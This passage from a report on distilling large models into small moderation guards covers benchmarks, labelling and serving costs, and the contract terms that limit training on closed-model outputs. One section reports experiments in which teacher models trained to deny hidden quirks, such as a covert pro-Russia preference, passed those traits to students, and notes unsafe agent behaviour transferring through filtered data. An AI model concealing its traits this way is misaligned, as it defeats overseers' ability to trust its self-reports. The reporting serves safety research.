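Shieldstral's ability to follow unfamiliar policies came largely from a small part of its 54 million training examples. An early version trained only on public datasets scored 61.1% on such policies. Adding 4.4 million synthetic examples, about 8% of the total, raised this to 84.4%. A language model made these by rewriting harmless texts to break one rule but not a closely related one, for instance by describing a beating but no kidnapping. The student then had to answer a question about each rule. Here the larger model helped mostly by writing well-chosen examples rather than by labelling existing messages.

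Iris Content Guard comes from a rival developer, Reflection, and fits OpenAI's caveat more closely. It has a fixed policy of 14 harm categories and takes no instructions. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026, *Iris Content Guard*) trained it on 60,361 labelled records and another 106,978 with soft labels from a larger in-house teacher. On Reflection's own benchmark, it scored 88.8% F1 on users' requests and 89.0% on responses, compared with 73.5% and 71.0% for Shieldstral and 74.7% and 64.7% for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b.

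That supports OpenAI's caveat, but Reflection wrote both the policy that Iris learned and the benchmark. On four public sets of requests with their original labels, Iris averaged 81.6%, Shieldstral 81.9% and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b 69.0%. Ovalle and colleagues then removed items whose labels conflicted with Reflection's policy, and the three scores rose to 94.1%, 87.4% and 86.2%. So part of gpt-oss-safeguard's apparent weakness came from following the policy it was given on items labeled under a different one. Cruz Filho and colleagues declined to score their students directly against other open guards because each guard divides harm into different categories.

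A benchmark by an outside party would help. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* tested guards on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. Artificial Analysis worked in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards, but says it carried out the analysis independently. It ran each guard as its developer documents, and reports missed harm separately from false alarms. But it tested only prompts, not model responses, and gave every policy-reading guard the same broad policy, so the benchmark does not measure how well those guards adapt to different policies. The only closed guard tested was OpenAI's moderation service, so the benchmark leaves out the frontier models a distiller would want as teachers.

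### Moderation without a teacher

*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* provides a baseline because its open models had no extra training. The study asked three open and four closed models whether Bluesky posts were rude, intolerant or threatening. It measured accuracy on posts where Bluesky's moderators and two of the researchers all agreed. The open models caught 81% to 97% of the violations and correctly passed 91% to 100% of the acceptable posts. The closed models caught 72% to 98% of the violations and correctly passed 93% to 99% of the acceptable posts.

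These figures partly reflect the providers' content filters. When a filter blocked a post before the model could answer, the study counted the block as a "yes". In the test of threats, Microsoft's filter blocked between 255 and 324 posts for each of the three closed models that ran on its service, which probably raised their scores for catching threats. The scoring also helped the open models, but less, because it left out posts on which they ran past a length limit, including 43 for gpt-oss-20b in the rudeness test.

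Posts with unanimous labels are also the easy ones to classify. On rudeness in general, pairs of human moderators agreed on 83% to 92% of posts, and the models agreed with Bluesky's moderators on 84% to 91%. Distillation can't make a guard much more accurate than that when people disagree about the right answer. The study covers only short English posts without images, links or replies, so it provides little evidence about long conversations or attempts to deceive the moderator.

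### Refusals copied from o1-mini

The picture changes when the student has to refuse harmful requests itself. In the o1-mini experiment described earlier, Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the makers of *SafePyramid*, trained their three students on the teacher's answers as they came, without filtering. The test used 3,150 other prompts in ten languages, six of which were absent from the training data. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was safe, unsafe or invalid, meaning incoherent or irrelevant. The researchers also measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and later repeated the training with only o1-mini's simplest refusals:

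| Student | Unsafe answers: before | After all answers | After simple refusals only | Maths: before | After all answers | After simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% | 60.6% | 53.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% | 92.1% | 87.5% | 87.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% | 70.4% | 62.6% | 61.5% |

Training consistently made Gemma and Qwen less safe. Over five runs each, they averaged 19.7% and 8.6% unsafe answers, respectively. Llama's rise in unsafe answers was not statistically significant. Its four listed runs average 12.4% (the paper gives 12.73%, apparently by mistake), almost the same as before training. In three of those runs, however, Llama gave fewer safe answers than before training and more invalid ones.

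Training all of Gemma's weights instead of a low-rank adapter still left it with 19.8% unsafe answers. Unsafe answers also rose in larger models, from 3.2% to 11.6% in a 13-billion-parameter Llama and from 4.8% to 11.6% in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen, they rose by less than one percentage point.

Some of Qwen's decline came from its becoming more fluent in Swahili, not less cautious. Before training, 87% of its Swahili answers were invalid, and a model has to write coherently to give usable help with a crime. As training improved its Swahili, invalid answers fell and unsafe ones increased. This is still a real increase in risk for Swahili speakers.

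Zhang and colleagues propose three causes. One is the teacher's "boundary" answers, which are safe but discuss a sensitive subject in detail. Asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, o1-mini wrote a short essay that mentioned motorways and employment and concluded that these were inseparable from his crimes. The distilled Gemma copied the form of a balanced essay and listed themes in Hitler's thinking that had appealed to Germans. A language model classed 33% of o1-mini's answers as boundary cases and 57% as simple refusals.

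Another proposed cause is that distillation magnifies the teacher's own weaknesses. O1-mini gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts, so it probably answered some training prompts unsafely too. The evidence is mostly by analogy with research on bias. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) lends some general support. It found that students pick up a teacher's errors disproportionately, and that this effect grows as training relies more on the teacher.

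The last proposed cause, which Zhang and colleagues consider the most important, is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task overwrites what a model learned before. Mathematics scores fell by between 4.6 and 7.8 points, which fits this explanation well. But the simple refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than they were at the start, while their mathematics scores hardly recovered. If forgetting were the main reason for the loss of safety, it is hard to see why safety would recover when mathematics scores hardly did.

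The results with cleaned data suggest that the boundary answers were the main cause of the problem, but the experiment changed more than one thing. The remaining 10% of o1-mini's answers fitted neither group and included any that complied with the harmful request. Training only on simple refusals removed these answers too, and shrank the dataset by 43%. A fairer test would remove the openly harmful answers first, then compare boundary and simple refusals in equal numbers. Even so, a team that copies refusals should filter them and compare the result with the original student as well as the teacher, since both steps take little effort.

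Distillation doesn't always pass on a teacher's faults. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher so cautious that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The students learned its safety behaviour without this habit.

### Why labels may transfer better than refusals

None of these studies trained one student on a teacher's labels and another on its refusals for the same prompts, so the explanation here is an inference. If a guard's training goes badly, the guard works poorly, but the main model stays as cautious as it was. Refusal training changes the main model itself, so bad training can make it less cautious. Gemma-2-2B had a lot of room to get worse, because before this training it had answered 95% of the test prompts without giving unsafe content.

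A label also leaves the student little room to learn the wrong thing. A refusal is free text, so a student can imitate its length, tone and layout without learning when to refuse. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this, since the refusals that worked best were short and uniform, which makes them nearly labels. OpenAI's figures for gpt-oss-20b also suggest that a model can get better at labelling without getting better at refusing. Training it to apply policies raised its accuracy on several policies at once by 11.5 points, but its resistance to attacks in chat fell slightly.

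The contrast between the scores is weaker evidence than it looks. Most guard benchmarks contain ordinary harmful and harmless messages, whereas Zhang and colleagues used prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training. A distilled guard might do badly on those prompts too. A direct test would train one student on a teacher's labels and another on the same teacher's refusals, using the same prompts, then attack both students in the same way.

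### Traits that nobody meant to copy

A student can also inherit traits that do not appear in its training data. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) tests whether a student trained on a model's answers might therefore reveal a fault that the model conceals. The study used 14 versions of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had given secret quirks, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained to deny having them. The students started as unmodified copies of Llama-3.3-70B and learned from these teachers' answers to ordinary chat prompts and their probabilities for the 20 most likely next words.

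The researchers then asked teachers and students about themselves. Under the most direct of three prompts, the teachers admitted their quirks 22% of the time and the students 65%. The students' figure is somewhat inflated because it is the highest reached at any point in training, but false admissions are unlikely to explain it. In a control, students of a teacher without any quirk almost never claimed to have 12 of the 14 quirks, and claimed the other two at most 16.5% of the time.

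In a separate comparison that used only the teachers' text, removing every answer in which a grader could see the quirk did not significantly change the rate of confession. One quirk was to become more cheerful as a conversation went on. The training data contained only single replies, which cannot show such a change, yet the students described the quirk more than 80% of the time. Researchers call this subliminal learning, where a trait passes through text that has no visible connection to it. The experiment measured the students' descriptions of themselves, which are weaker evidence of how they would behave than direct tests of behavior.

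Transfer depended heavily on whether the student and teacher shared a base model. Under the same prompt, the confession rate was 63% for Llama-3.1-70B, which has the same base as the teachers but different later training, and 18% for Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model with a different base. This is fairly reassuring for someone who distils a closed model into another company's open one, since the two seldom share a base. A developer that distils its own closed model into an open release may have more reason for concern.

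However, simple traits can pass between model families. In a second experiment, Prasanna and colleagues told a Qwen model to love a particular animal, had it answer chat prompts and mathematics problems, and removed every answer that mentioned the animal. A Llama student trained on the rest named that animal as its favourite 34% of the time. Rewording the prompts reduced this to 22% and left the student's gain in mathematics intact. Rewording the answers reduced it to 5% but also removed much of that gain.

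Training for 16 passes over 1,000 examples, instead of one pass over 16,000, reduced the preference to 2% with no loss in mathematics. The researchers do not know why this works, and a favourite animal is a much simpler trait than a hidden aim. Another technique is to request the unwanted trait during training so that the student does not adopt it as a default. This worked well only when the request named the trait precisely, which a distiller cannot do without knowing what is wrong with the teacher.

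The student picked up little of the preference from mathematics problems alone, perhaps because their answers can be worded in so few ways. If that is the reason, a guard trained on one-word labels should inherit less than one trained on written explanations, though Prasanna and colleagues did not test guards.

More serious traits have passed between agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), training on filtered data raised unsafe behaviour by 34.3 percentage points in one setting, though results varied widely between training runs. The student's scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within three points of the baseline, so a check for lost capability would have missed the change. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) recommends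 running adversarial safety tests on the student even when the training data looks harmless, especially when the student shares a base architecture with an outside teacher.

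## What does it cost?

A small guard model is cheap to make. A current closed teacher model can label 100,000 messages for a few hundred dollars, and training a small student model on them costs less. Most of the money goes to running the guard, dealing with its mistakes and keeping it up to date.

### The price of a label

The total cost has five parts:

$$C = N\,(t_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}) + C_{\text{check}} + C_{\text{train}} + C_{\text{test}} + C_{\text{serve}}$$

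The first term is the cost of the teacher's labels. $N$ is the number of labels, $t_{\text{in}}$ is the number of tokens in each request, $t_{\text{out}}$ is the number in the teacher's reply, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per input and output token. Each request contains the policy as well as the message, so a longer policy raises the cost of every label. $C_{\text{check}}$ is the cost of having people check a sample of the teacher's labels, $C_{\text{train}}$ is the cost of renting processors to train the student, and $C_{\text{test}}$ is the cost of a separate test set. $C_{\text{serve}}$ is the cost of running the finished guard, which continues for as long as anyone uses it.

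Suppose a team wants labels for 100,000 prompts, with 600 input tokens and 150 output tokens for each. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of guard models and general models used as guards, listed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens. At those prices, each label costs $0.00105 for input and $0.0021 for output, so the full set costs $315. Output accounts for two-thirds of that cost, although it is only a fifth of the tokens.

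Prices for newer models are the November 2026 rates listed in *AgentDoG2* (2026), a Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory paper on guards for AI agents. The last column below includes an assumed 2,000 tokens of reasoning by the teacher before each answer. Providers generally charge for reasoning at the output price, even when they hide the text.

| Teacher | Price per million tokens (input / output) | 100,000 labels, no reasoning | 100,000 labels, long reasoning |
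|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (closed) | $1.75 / $14 | $315 | $3,115 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol (closed) | $2 / $10 | $270 | $2,270 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | $0.30 / $1.20 | $36 | $276 |

With long reasoning, output accounts for 95% of GPT-6.1-Sol's bill, so prompt length hardly affects the total. The open-weight teacher costs roughly an eighth as much as GPT-6.1-Sol in both cases, and it avoids the question of whether a closed model's terms permit this use.

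Paying people for the same 100,000 labels would cost far more, at $8,300 or 8.3 cents a label. That rate comes from *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, a comparison of human and machine labels. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid six people £9 an hour to label 5,000 TikTok comments, which cost $416 including fees.

The average of 8.3 cents overstates the price of a training label, because the 1,200 comments in the evaluation set each received three or six judgments, while the 3,800 used for training received one each. The six people made 8,150 judgments at about five cents each, so 100,000 single judgments would cost closer to $5,100. But the comments were short, with a median of 13 words. Labeling email-length messages would take longer and cost more.

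### What $28 of labels bought

Hakimi and colleagues wanted a small classifier that recognises hostility to immigrants in German political comments. They used an open-weight Llama model to pick out the 25,974 comments about immigration from a collection of 277,902, for about $6 of computing. GPT-5.2 then labelled those comments for $28. The two steps cost about $34 in total, whereas labelling the whole collection with GPT-5.2 at the same rate would have cost $300.

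OpenAI charged half its normal price because the requests could wait up to 24 hours, a delay that a team building a training set can easily accept. The same discount would cut the $315 in the example to about $158. The study estimated that it used 8.1 million input tokens and 2.1 million output tokens, which the formula prices at about $22 after the discount, but the actual invoice was higher. A team should budget for errors of this size.

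The researchers trained four small classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the majority view of human annotators. The scores are macro-F1:

| Classifier | 3,800 human labels | GPT-5.2 labels for the same 3,800 comments | 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 |
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 |
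| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 |

On the same comments, GPT-5.2's labels were about as useful as a single crowd worker's for three classifiers and more useful for the fourth. The full set of 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels was more useful than the human labels for three of the four. This second comparison is a fair test of what a budget can buy, but it doesn't show that each GPT-5.2 label is better, because there were more than six times as many of them. Hakimi and colleagues put the cost of the machine labels at roughly a tenth of the cost of the human ones. At five cents per human judgment, the ratio is about a seventh.

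The wording of the request mattered as well as the choice of model. When the researchers asked directly whether each comment was anti-immigrant, GPT-5.2 labelled 30.2% of them that way. When they instead asked two questions, whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively, the share fell to 21.8%, almost exactly the human rate in the evaluation set. With 3,800 labels, the two-question version raised every classifier's score by 0.018 to 0.050. It probably cost a few dollars more in output tokens.

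Extra reasoning was much worse value. The researchers also labelled the comments with Qwen3.5, an open-weight model that they ran on their own processors. The job took 2.5 processor-hours without reasoning, worth about $7 at cloud prices, and 26 hours with it, worth about $73. Reasoning raised agreement with the human labels only from 76.0% to 77.6%. GPT-5.2 reached 82.6% using the same two questions, and Qwen3.5 with reasoning cost more than twice as much, so an open-weight teacher isn't always cheaper.

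Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels were also more confident in their mistakes than those trained on human labels. Between 11% and 30% of their errors had a confidence above 0.90, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. Many moderation teams save money by having people review only the cases the classifier is unsure about, so with machine-labelled training data, a larger share of the errors would escape review.

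### Checking, training and testing

In the same study, each training run on the 24,774 labels took about half an hour on one graphics processor, so a run on 100,000 would take around two hours. Ten runs of that length would cost about $60 at $2.79 an hour, the rate Hakimi and colleagues quote for a faster processor. These students had between 110 and 278 million parameters. A student with several billion parameters would cost more to train. For example, using four processors for a day would cost about $270 at the same rate.

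A modest budget for the example might total $610: $270 for labels from GPT-6.1-Sol, $100 for one person to check 2,000 of them, $60 for training, and $180 for three people to label each of 1,200 test messages. People see only about 3% of the messages, but their work accounts for nearly half the cost. A team under pressure will be tempted to cut this human work, although it is the only independent check on the teacher.

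### Serving short messages

Waibl and colleagues tested 33 systems from 17 developers and measured delay and cost as well as accuracy. Their main test of incoming messages has 1,100 harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones. The price they list as "cost per pass" covers one run through all 1,400 prompts, not one prompt. GPT-5.2's $0.69 per pass is therefore about $0.49 per 1,000 messages. Here are seven of the systems, converted to that unit where necessary:

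| System | Weights | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms | Delay | Cost per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, self-hosted | Open | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s | $0.129 |
| gpt-oss-120b, paid service | Open | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s | $0.064 |
| Ministral 3B, paid service | Open | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 s | $0.029 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 92.1% | 0.9% | 1.42 s | $0.393 |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 s | $0.493 |
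| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, paid service | Open | 89.0% | 0.0% | 0.51 s | $0.079 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Closed | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 s | Free |

On this test, an operator gains nothing by paying for a large closed model. However, the closed models are about a year old or more, and all the general models received the same one-line instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained ten points of accuracy from a longer instruction, so a better prompt might improve some of the others too.

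Qwen3Guard's lead also depends on how its labels are counted. It sorts messages into safe, controversial and unsafe, and the 94.9% comes from the stricter setting, which counts "controversial" as harmful. If only "unsafe" counts, it catches 82.3%. The benchmark deliberately leaves out borderline messages, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms the stricter setting would raise on them.

The self-hosted guard looks expensive in the table because it handled one message at a time, which leaves most of a processor idle. When Waibl and colleagues ran it on up to 512 messages at once, known as batching, its cost fell from $0.129 to $0.004 per 1,000 messages, from twice the price of gpt-oss-120b to about a fifteenth of it. Across ten self-hosted guards, the median saving was 26-fold, of which a factor of about 1.6 came from using a processor with a lower hourly rate. Prices for paid services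 already include the saving from batching, because the provider batches the requests of many customers.

Batching increases the number of messages a processor can handle per hour, but each message may wait longer for its answer. At 10.3 milliseconds per message, a full batch of 512 takes about five seconds. That is fast enough for a forum that reviews posts after they appear, but too slow for a chatbot. A chatbot's operator would use smaller batches and pay a price between the two.

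The ranking changes when requests are disguised. On four sets of prompts meant to slip past a guard, GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 15.9% of similarly disguised harmless ones. Every specialised detector flagged more than a quarter of the harmless requests. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b came close to GPT-5.2, catching 88.2% and wrongly flagging 14.7%, and it cost $0.14 per 1,000 messages compared with $1.05 for GPT-5.2. Waibl and colleagues did not run moderation guards such as Qwen3Guard on these sets, so the comparison doesn't show how a distilled moderation guard would do.

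### Serving guards for long agent runs

An agent can take dozens of actions on one task, and a guard may have to read the whole record to detect a problem. In the longest benchmark in *AgentDoG2*, a record averages 49 uses of software tools and about 57,500 tokens. Reading 1,000 of these records costs $115 at GPT-6.1-Sol's input price. The four-billion-parameter AgentDoG2 guard would cost about $1.70 per 1,000 records, based on the hosted price of the model it was built from.

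Checking only at the end of a run is cheaper, but too late to stop a harmful action. A guard that rereads the growing record after every tool use would process about 1.4 million tokens per run. Before any discount for repeated text, that costs about four cents with the small guard and $2.80 with GPT-6.1-Sol, which could easily be more than the task itself costs.

Averaged over three benchmarks, the small guard judged 80.6% of runs correctly and GPT-6.1-Sol judged 78.5%, though GPT-6.1-Sol had the better F1 for finding unsafe runs, 80.1 to 76.6. Which model was more accurate depended on the benchmark. The small guard led by 80.3% to 62.7% on the benchmark with the longest runs, but *AgentDoG2* built that benchmark with the same system that generated its training data, though from separate sources. On R-Judge, an older benchmark from another group, GPT-6.1-Sol led by 94.9% to 83.3%.

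A cheap guard made for chat is no substitute. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, from the family that scored best on the test of short messages, had an F1 of zero on the longest agent runs, meaning it flagged essentially none of the unsafe ones.

The paper also reports a speedup of almost 100 times over its own earlier guards, which wrote out their reasoning, but not over closed models. A variant that returns a verdict without writing any text was 104 to 185 times faster than its predecessors on runs of about 4,000 tokens. On the longest runs it was 4 to 21 times faster, because most of the remaining time is spent reading the record.

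### When self-hosting pays

A paid service charges per message, while a rented processor costs the same whether it is busy or idle. If $F$ is the fixed monthly cost of self-hosting and $p$ the service's price per message, self-hosting becomes cheaper above a monthly volume of

$$V = \frac{F}{p}$$

This ignores the guard's own cost per message, which is close to zero until the processor is full. Waibl and colleagues rented theirs for batching at $1.50 an hour, or $1,095 for a month of 730 hours. Running Qwen3Guard 8B in full batches, it could handle about 255 million short messages in that time. The last column adds an assumed $3,000 a month for part of an engineer's time:

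| Paid alternative | Price per 1,000 messages | Break-even, processor only | Break-even with staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $0.493 | 2.2 million a month | 8.3 million a month |
| gpt-oss-120b | $0.064 | 17 million a month | 64 million a month |
| Ministral 3B | $0.029 | 38 million a month | 141 million a month |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Free | Never | Never |

Whether hosting a guard model saves money depends far more on the alternative than on the guard. A busy forum can save money by hosting its own guard instead of paying for a large closed model, but only a very large platform can save money compared with paying another company to host a small open-weight model. Many comparisons of open and closed guards leave out this last option, although it is often the cheapest way to use an open model. It doesn't solve the privacy problem, because messages still go to an outside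 company.

If messages can wait, a forum could check a million posts a month in overnight batches. It would need a graphics processor for about three hours, which costs about $4. A very small guard, like the fastest student from Cruz Filho and colleagues, can run without a graphics processor. If a suitable server cost $50 a month, it would be cheaper than GPT-5.2 above about 100,000 messages a month.

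Self-hosting costs more than a free service at any volume of messages, so it makes sense only if the extra accuracy is worth the price. At the benchmark's rates, on a forum with 50,000 messages a month, 500 of them harmful, OpenAI's free service would miss about 130 harmful messages and Qwen3Guard about 26. Renting a processor all month to run Qwen3Guard would cost about $10.50 for each of the 104 additional messages caught. The free service does better on some harms than its average suggests. It caught 95% of prompts about physical harm and 87% of those about self-harm, against 98% and 91% for Qwen3Guard, so a small support forum could reasonably choose it. It is a poor choice for an online marketplace because it caught only 38% of prompts about scams and other manipulation, compared with 93% for Qwen3Guard.

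### Costs that price lists omit

Reviewing false alarms can easily cost more than running the guard. Suppose a forum has a million messages a month, 1% of them harmful, and a person reviews every message the guard flags. Ministral 3B would cost $29 for the month. It wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless prompts in one test. At that rate it would flag nearly 17,000 of the forum's harmless messages, and reviewing them at five cents each would cost about $840. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector with a free tier, wrongly flagged 20.3% in the same test, which would raise the cost of reviewing false alarms to about $10,000 a month. If nobody reviews the flagged messages, the forum's users are left to deal with the mistakes.

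The cost of false alarms is uncertain even when a model raises none in testing. Qwen3Guard raised none on 300 harmless prompts, but with so few prompts, the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 1.3%. At that rate, a million messages could produce almost 13,000 false alarms. Real messages also include borderline cases that the benchmark leaves out.

Engineering costs more than any of the computing. Two weeks of an engineer's time at $100 an hour costs $8,000, about thirteen times the $610 budget for making the guard. Some of that time goes on work that never appears in a published comparison. Hakimi and colleagues, for instance, left out an early trial in which ten people answered a single question about each comment and barely agreed with one another. That failure led to the two-question design that the cheap labels depended on. Engineers also spend time on practical problems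 with running a model. In the test of incoming messages, gpt-oss-20b gave a usable verdict on only 1,124 of 1,400 prompts on average, so its operator would have to decide how to handle the other fifth.

Labelling abusive material also harms some of the people who do it. Hakimi and colleagues give this as a reason, besides price, to use machine labels. Machine labels reduce how much of the material people have to read, though people still need to label the test data.

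A guard with a fixed policy also needs retraining as threats change. The Shanghai laboratory's previous four-billion-parameter guard identified the source, type and consequence of a failure with 35.4% accuracy on the laboratory's older benchmark for agents, but with 19.7% accuracy on the version that added new kinds of risk. The retrained guard scored about 42% on both. For the guard in the example, a fresh set of 100,000 labels and a new human test set every three months would cost $1,800 a year, plus the time someone spends checking whether the old guard still works.

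A guard that reads its policy with each message, such as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, avoids some of this retraining. At a million messages a month, it costs $79 a month through a paid service, or about $950 a year. But that estimate is based on the benchmark's short prompts, and sending a 2,000-token policy with every message would add about $140 a month. Retraining a small guard may still be cheaper for an operator whose rules are long and seldom change.

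## Who is allowed to use a closed model as a teacher?

Anyone who buys labels from GPT-6.1-Sol, at $270 for 100,000, also accepts a contract that limits what they may train on those labels. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to use a model's answers to build something that competes with it. A company that copies a chatbot to sell a rival one clearly breaks that rule, but it is much less clear whether a charity breaks it by copying moderation skill into a small guard model and giving the guard away. This uncertainty matters more than it did a year ago because OpenAI and Anthropic now close tens of thousands of accounts on suspicion of distillation.

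### OpenAI's exception for classifiers

OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement covers businesses and developers that use its models. The customer owns the model's answers, because OpenAI assigns them any rights it has in those answers. But the customer promises not to use the answers to develop AI models that "compete with OpenAI's products and services" (page 2), unless a "Permitted Exception" applies (defined on page 9).

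Under the exception, a customer may build models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as it does not distribute them or make them commercially available to third parties. The customer may also fine-tune models that OpenAI supplies for fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, a separate statement of the contract, contain the same rule and state the exception next to the ban.

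A guard model is a classifier, so the charity can train one on OpenAI's labels and run it on its own forum, even if it would otherwise have bought moderation from OpenAI. Although the exception appears designed for guard models, it doesn't cover distributing them, even for free. It therefore stops applying once the charity uploads the weights for others to download, and it excludes every open guard model for the same reason.

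A model that falls outside the exception does not necessarily break the contract, since the ban applies only to models that compete with OpenAI. It is hard to say whether a free guard competes, because the agreement does not define "compete". OpenAI could argue that it does, since OpenAI runs a moderation service, publishes gpt-oss-safeguard and sells general models that operators use as moderators. An operator that switches from GPT-5.2 to a downloaded guard stops paying OpenAI about $0.49 per 1,000 messages. The exception for private classifiers also suggests that OpenAI thinks some classifiers could compete.

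The charity could answer that a free guard takes no sales from OpenAI, whose moderation service is also free, and that a small model which only returns labels is no substitute for ChatGPT. This argument seems persuasive for a guard that applies one forum's rules or covers a language OpenAI serves badly, but weaker for a general guard advertised as better than OpenAI's own. GLiGuard, which learned its harm categories from GPT-4.1, is outside the exception because Fastino published the weights. Fastino may still have complied with the terms, because GLiGuard may not count as competing or Fastino may have had permission.

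| What a customer trains on OpenAI's answers | Position under the agreement |
|---|---|
| A classifier for its own use only | Allowed, even if it competes |
| The same classifier, with its weights published free | Allowed only if it does not compete |
| The same classifier, sold to other companies | Allowed only if it does not compete, which is harder to argue |
| An open chat model trained on refusals | Allowed only if it does not compete, which is harder to argue |
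| A model that OpenAI supplies for fine-tuning | Allowed, but the student stays with OpenAI |

A chat model trained on refusals is in a weaker position than a guard. It isn't a classifier, so the exception does not cover it even in private use, and it does roughly what ChatGPT does. Zhang and colleagues trained small models of this kind on o1-mini's answers for research, but the exception does not mention research or safety.

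Some owners of closed models allow distillation. OpenAI offers distillation tools to its business customers, according to CNAS (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The student is another OpenAI model, so this route doesn't produce an open one. An owner can also distil its own closed model into open ones, as Black Forest Labs did when it made smaller open-weight versions of its premium image generator (CNAS, 2026).

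A team that wants certainty could ask OpenAI to write permission into its order form, the document that sets out a customer's purchase. Order forms take precedence over the rest of the agreement, so this permission would override the ban.

If a small team misjudges what the terms allow, the most likely penalty is losing its account. The agreement rules out claims for lost profits, except those OpenAI brings against a customer who breaks the restrictions. It also caps most claims at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, which for a labelling job might be a few hundred dollars. The cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and publishing a guard after reading the clause and deciding to ignore it could well count as wilful. OpenAI can also ask a court to order the customer to stop.

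The agreement lists the sections that stay in force after the contract ends, and the section containing the ban is not among them. A team could therefore argue that it is free to train on its old labels once it has closed its account. OpenAI would presumably reply that the team accepted the labels on condition that it not use them that way. A small charity would be unwise to base a public release on the team's argument.

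### Anthropic, Google and the rules on content

Anthropic forbids customers to train "competing AI models", which raises the same difficulty about a guard. Google's position is similar. In testimony on a US Senate committee's website, Toner (2026) said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each concluded that Chinese firms broke their terms of service by distilling their models to train direct competitors. Toner calls this a contractual violation, so the usual remedies are those of a business dispute. The three companies also based the breach on competition rather than on distillation itself, which gives the maker of a small guard some room to argue that its model doesn't compete with theirs.

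A team can be barred from using a closed model because of the country it works in, even if it doesn't compete with the provider. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) states that the company does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. A Chinese safety company therefore cannot become a customer, whatever it wants to build. OpenAI also limits its services to a list of supported countries.

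Guard builders must also follow content rules. A training set needs examples that break the policy, and teams often have a language model write them, as Mistral AI did for Shieldstral. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, checking the other four clause by clause against Anthropic's, which were the most extensive. All five prohibited illegal activity, inciting violence, endangering children and abusing the platform. All but xAI also prohibited harmful content such as bullying or encouraging suicide.

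Writing a threat to train a classifier that catches threats is not inciting violence, and a provider would probably agree if someone explained the purpose, but software usually screens the request first. Davidson and colleagues conclude that researchers have to guess what vague terms mean and hope the company reads them the same way. They found Google's rules especially hard to assemble because Google has a general policy for generative AI rather than a separate one for its Gemini models. None of the fifteen headings in their overview concerns training other models, so a researcher who relied on it could miss the rule that matters most for distillation.

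A company's own products don't reliably show what its terms allow, either. Davidson and colleagues point out that OpenAI's terms describe its services as not intended for diagnosing or treating illness, yet it launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. A team could easily make this mistake with classifiers by assuming that OpenAI must welcome open guards because it publishes one.

Trusted-access programmes let users ask a closed model more, but this does not in itself give them permission to train another model on the answers.

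### People who only download the data

Suppose the charity publishes its 100,000 labelled messages but no model. A student in another country downloads them, trains a guard and releases the weights. The student never accepted OpenAI's terms. She is not one of the charity's "End Users" either, because the agreement uses that term for people who use the customer's account or applications.

The result may be the same even if she is also an OpenAI customer. Her own contract restricts what she does with "Output", which it defines as the model's response to input from her and her users. Another clause says that responses generated for other users do not count as hers. On a plain reading, then, the ban does not apply to her use of the charity's labels. OpenAI would also struggle to claim that it owns the labels, because it assigned its rights in them to the charity.

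The charity's own position is less secure. The clause on competition forbids only developing a competing model, which the charity has not done. But the agreement also incorporates OpenAI's other policies, including one on sharing and publication, and OpenAI can suspend a customer it believes has broken any of them. A dataset's publisher can also attach a licence with conditions that do bind people who download it. None of this is a legal ruling, and a court might be unsympathetic to a company that had a friend publish the data to avoid the ban.

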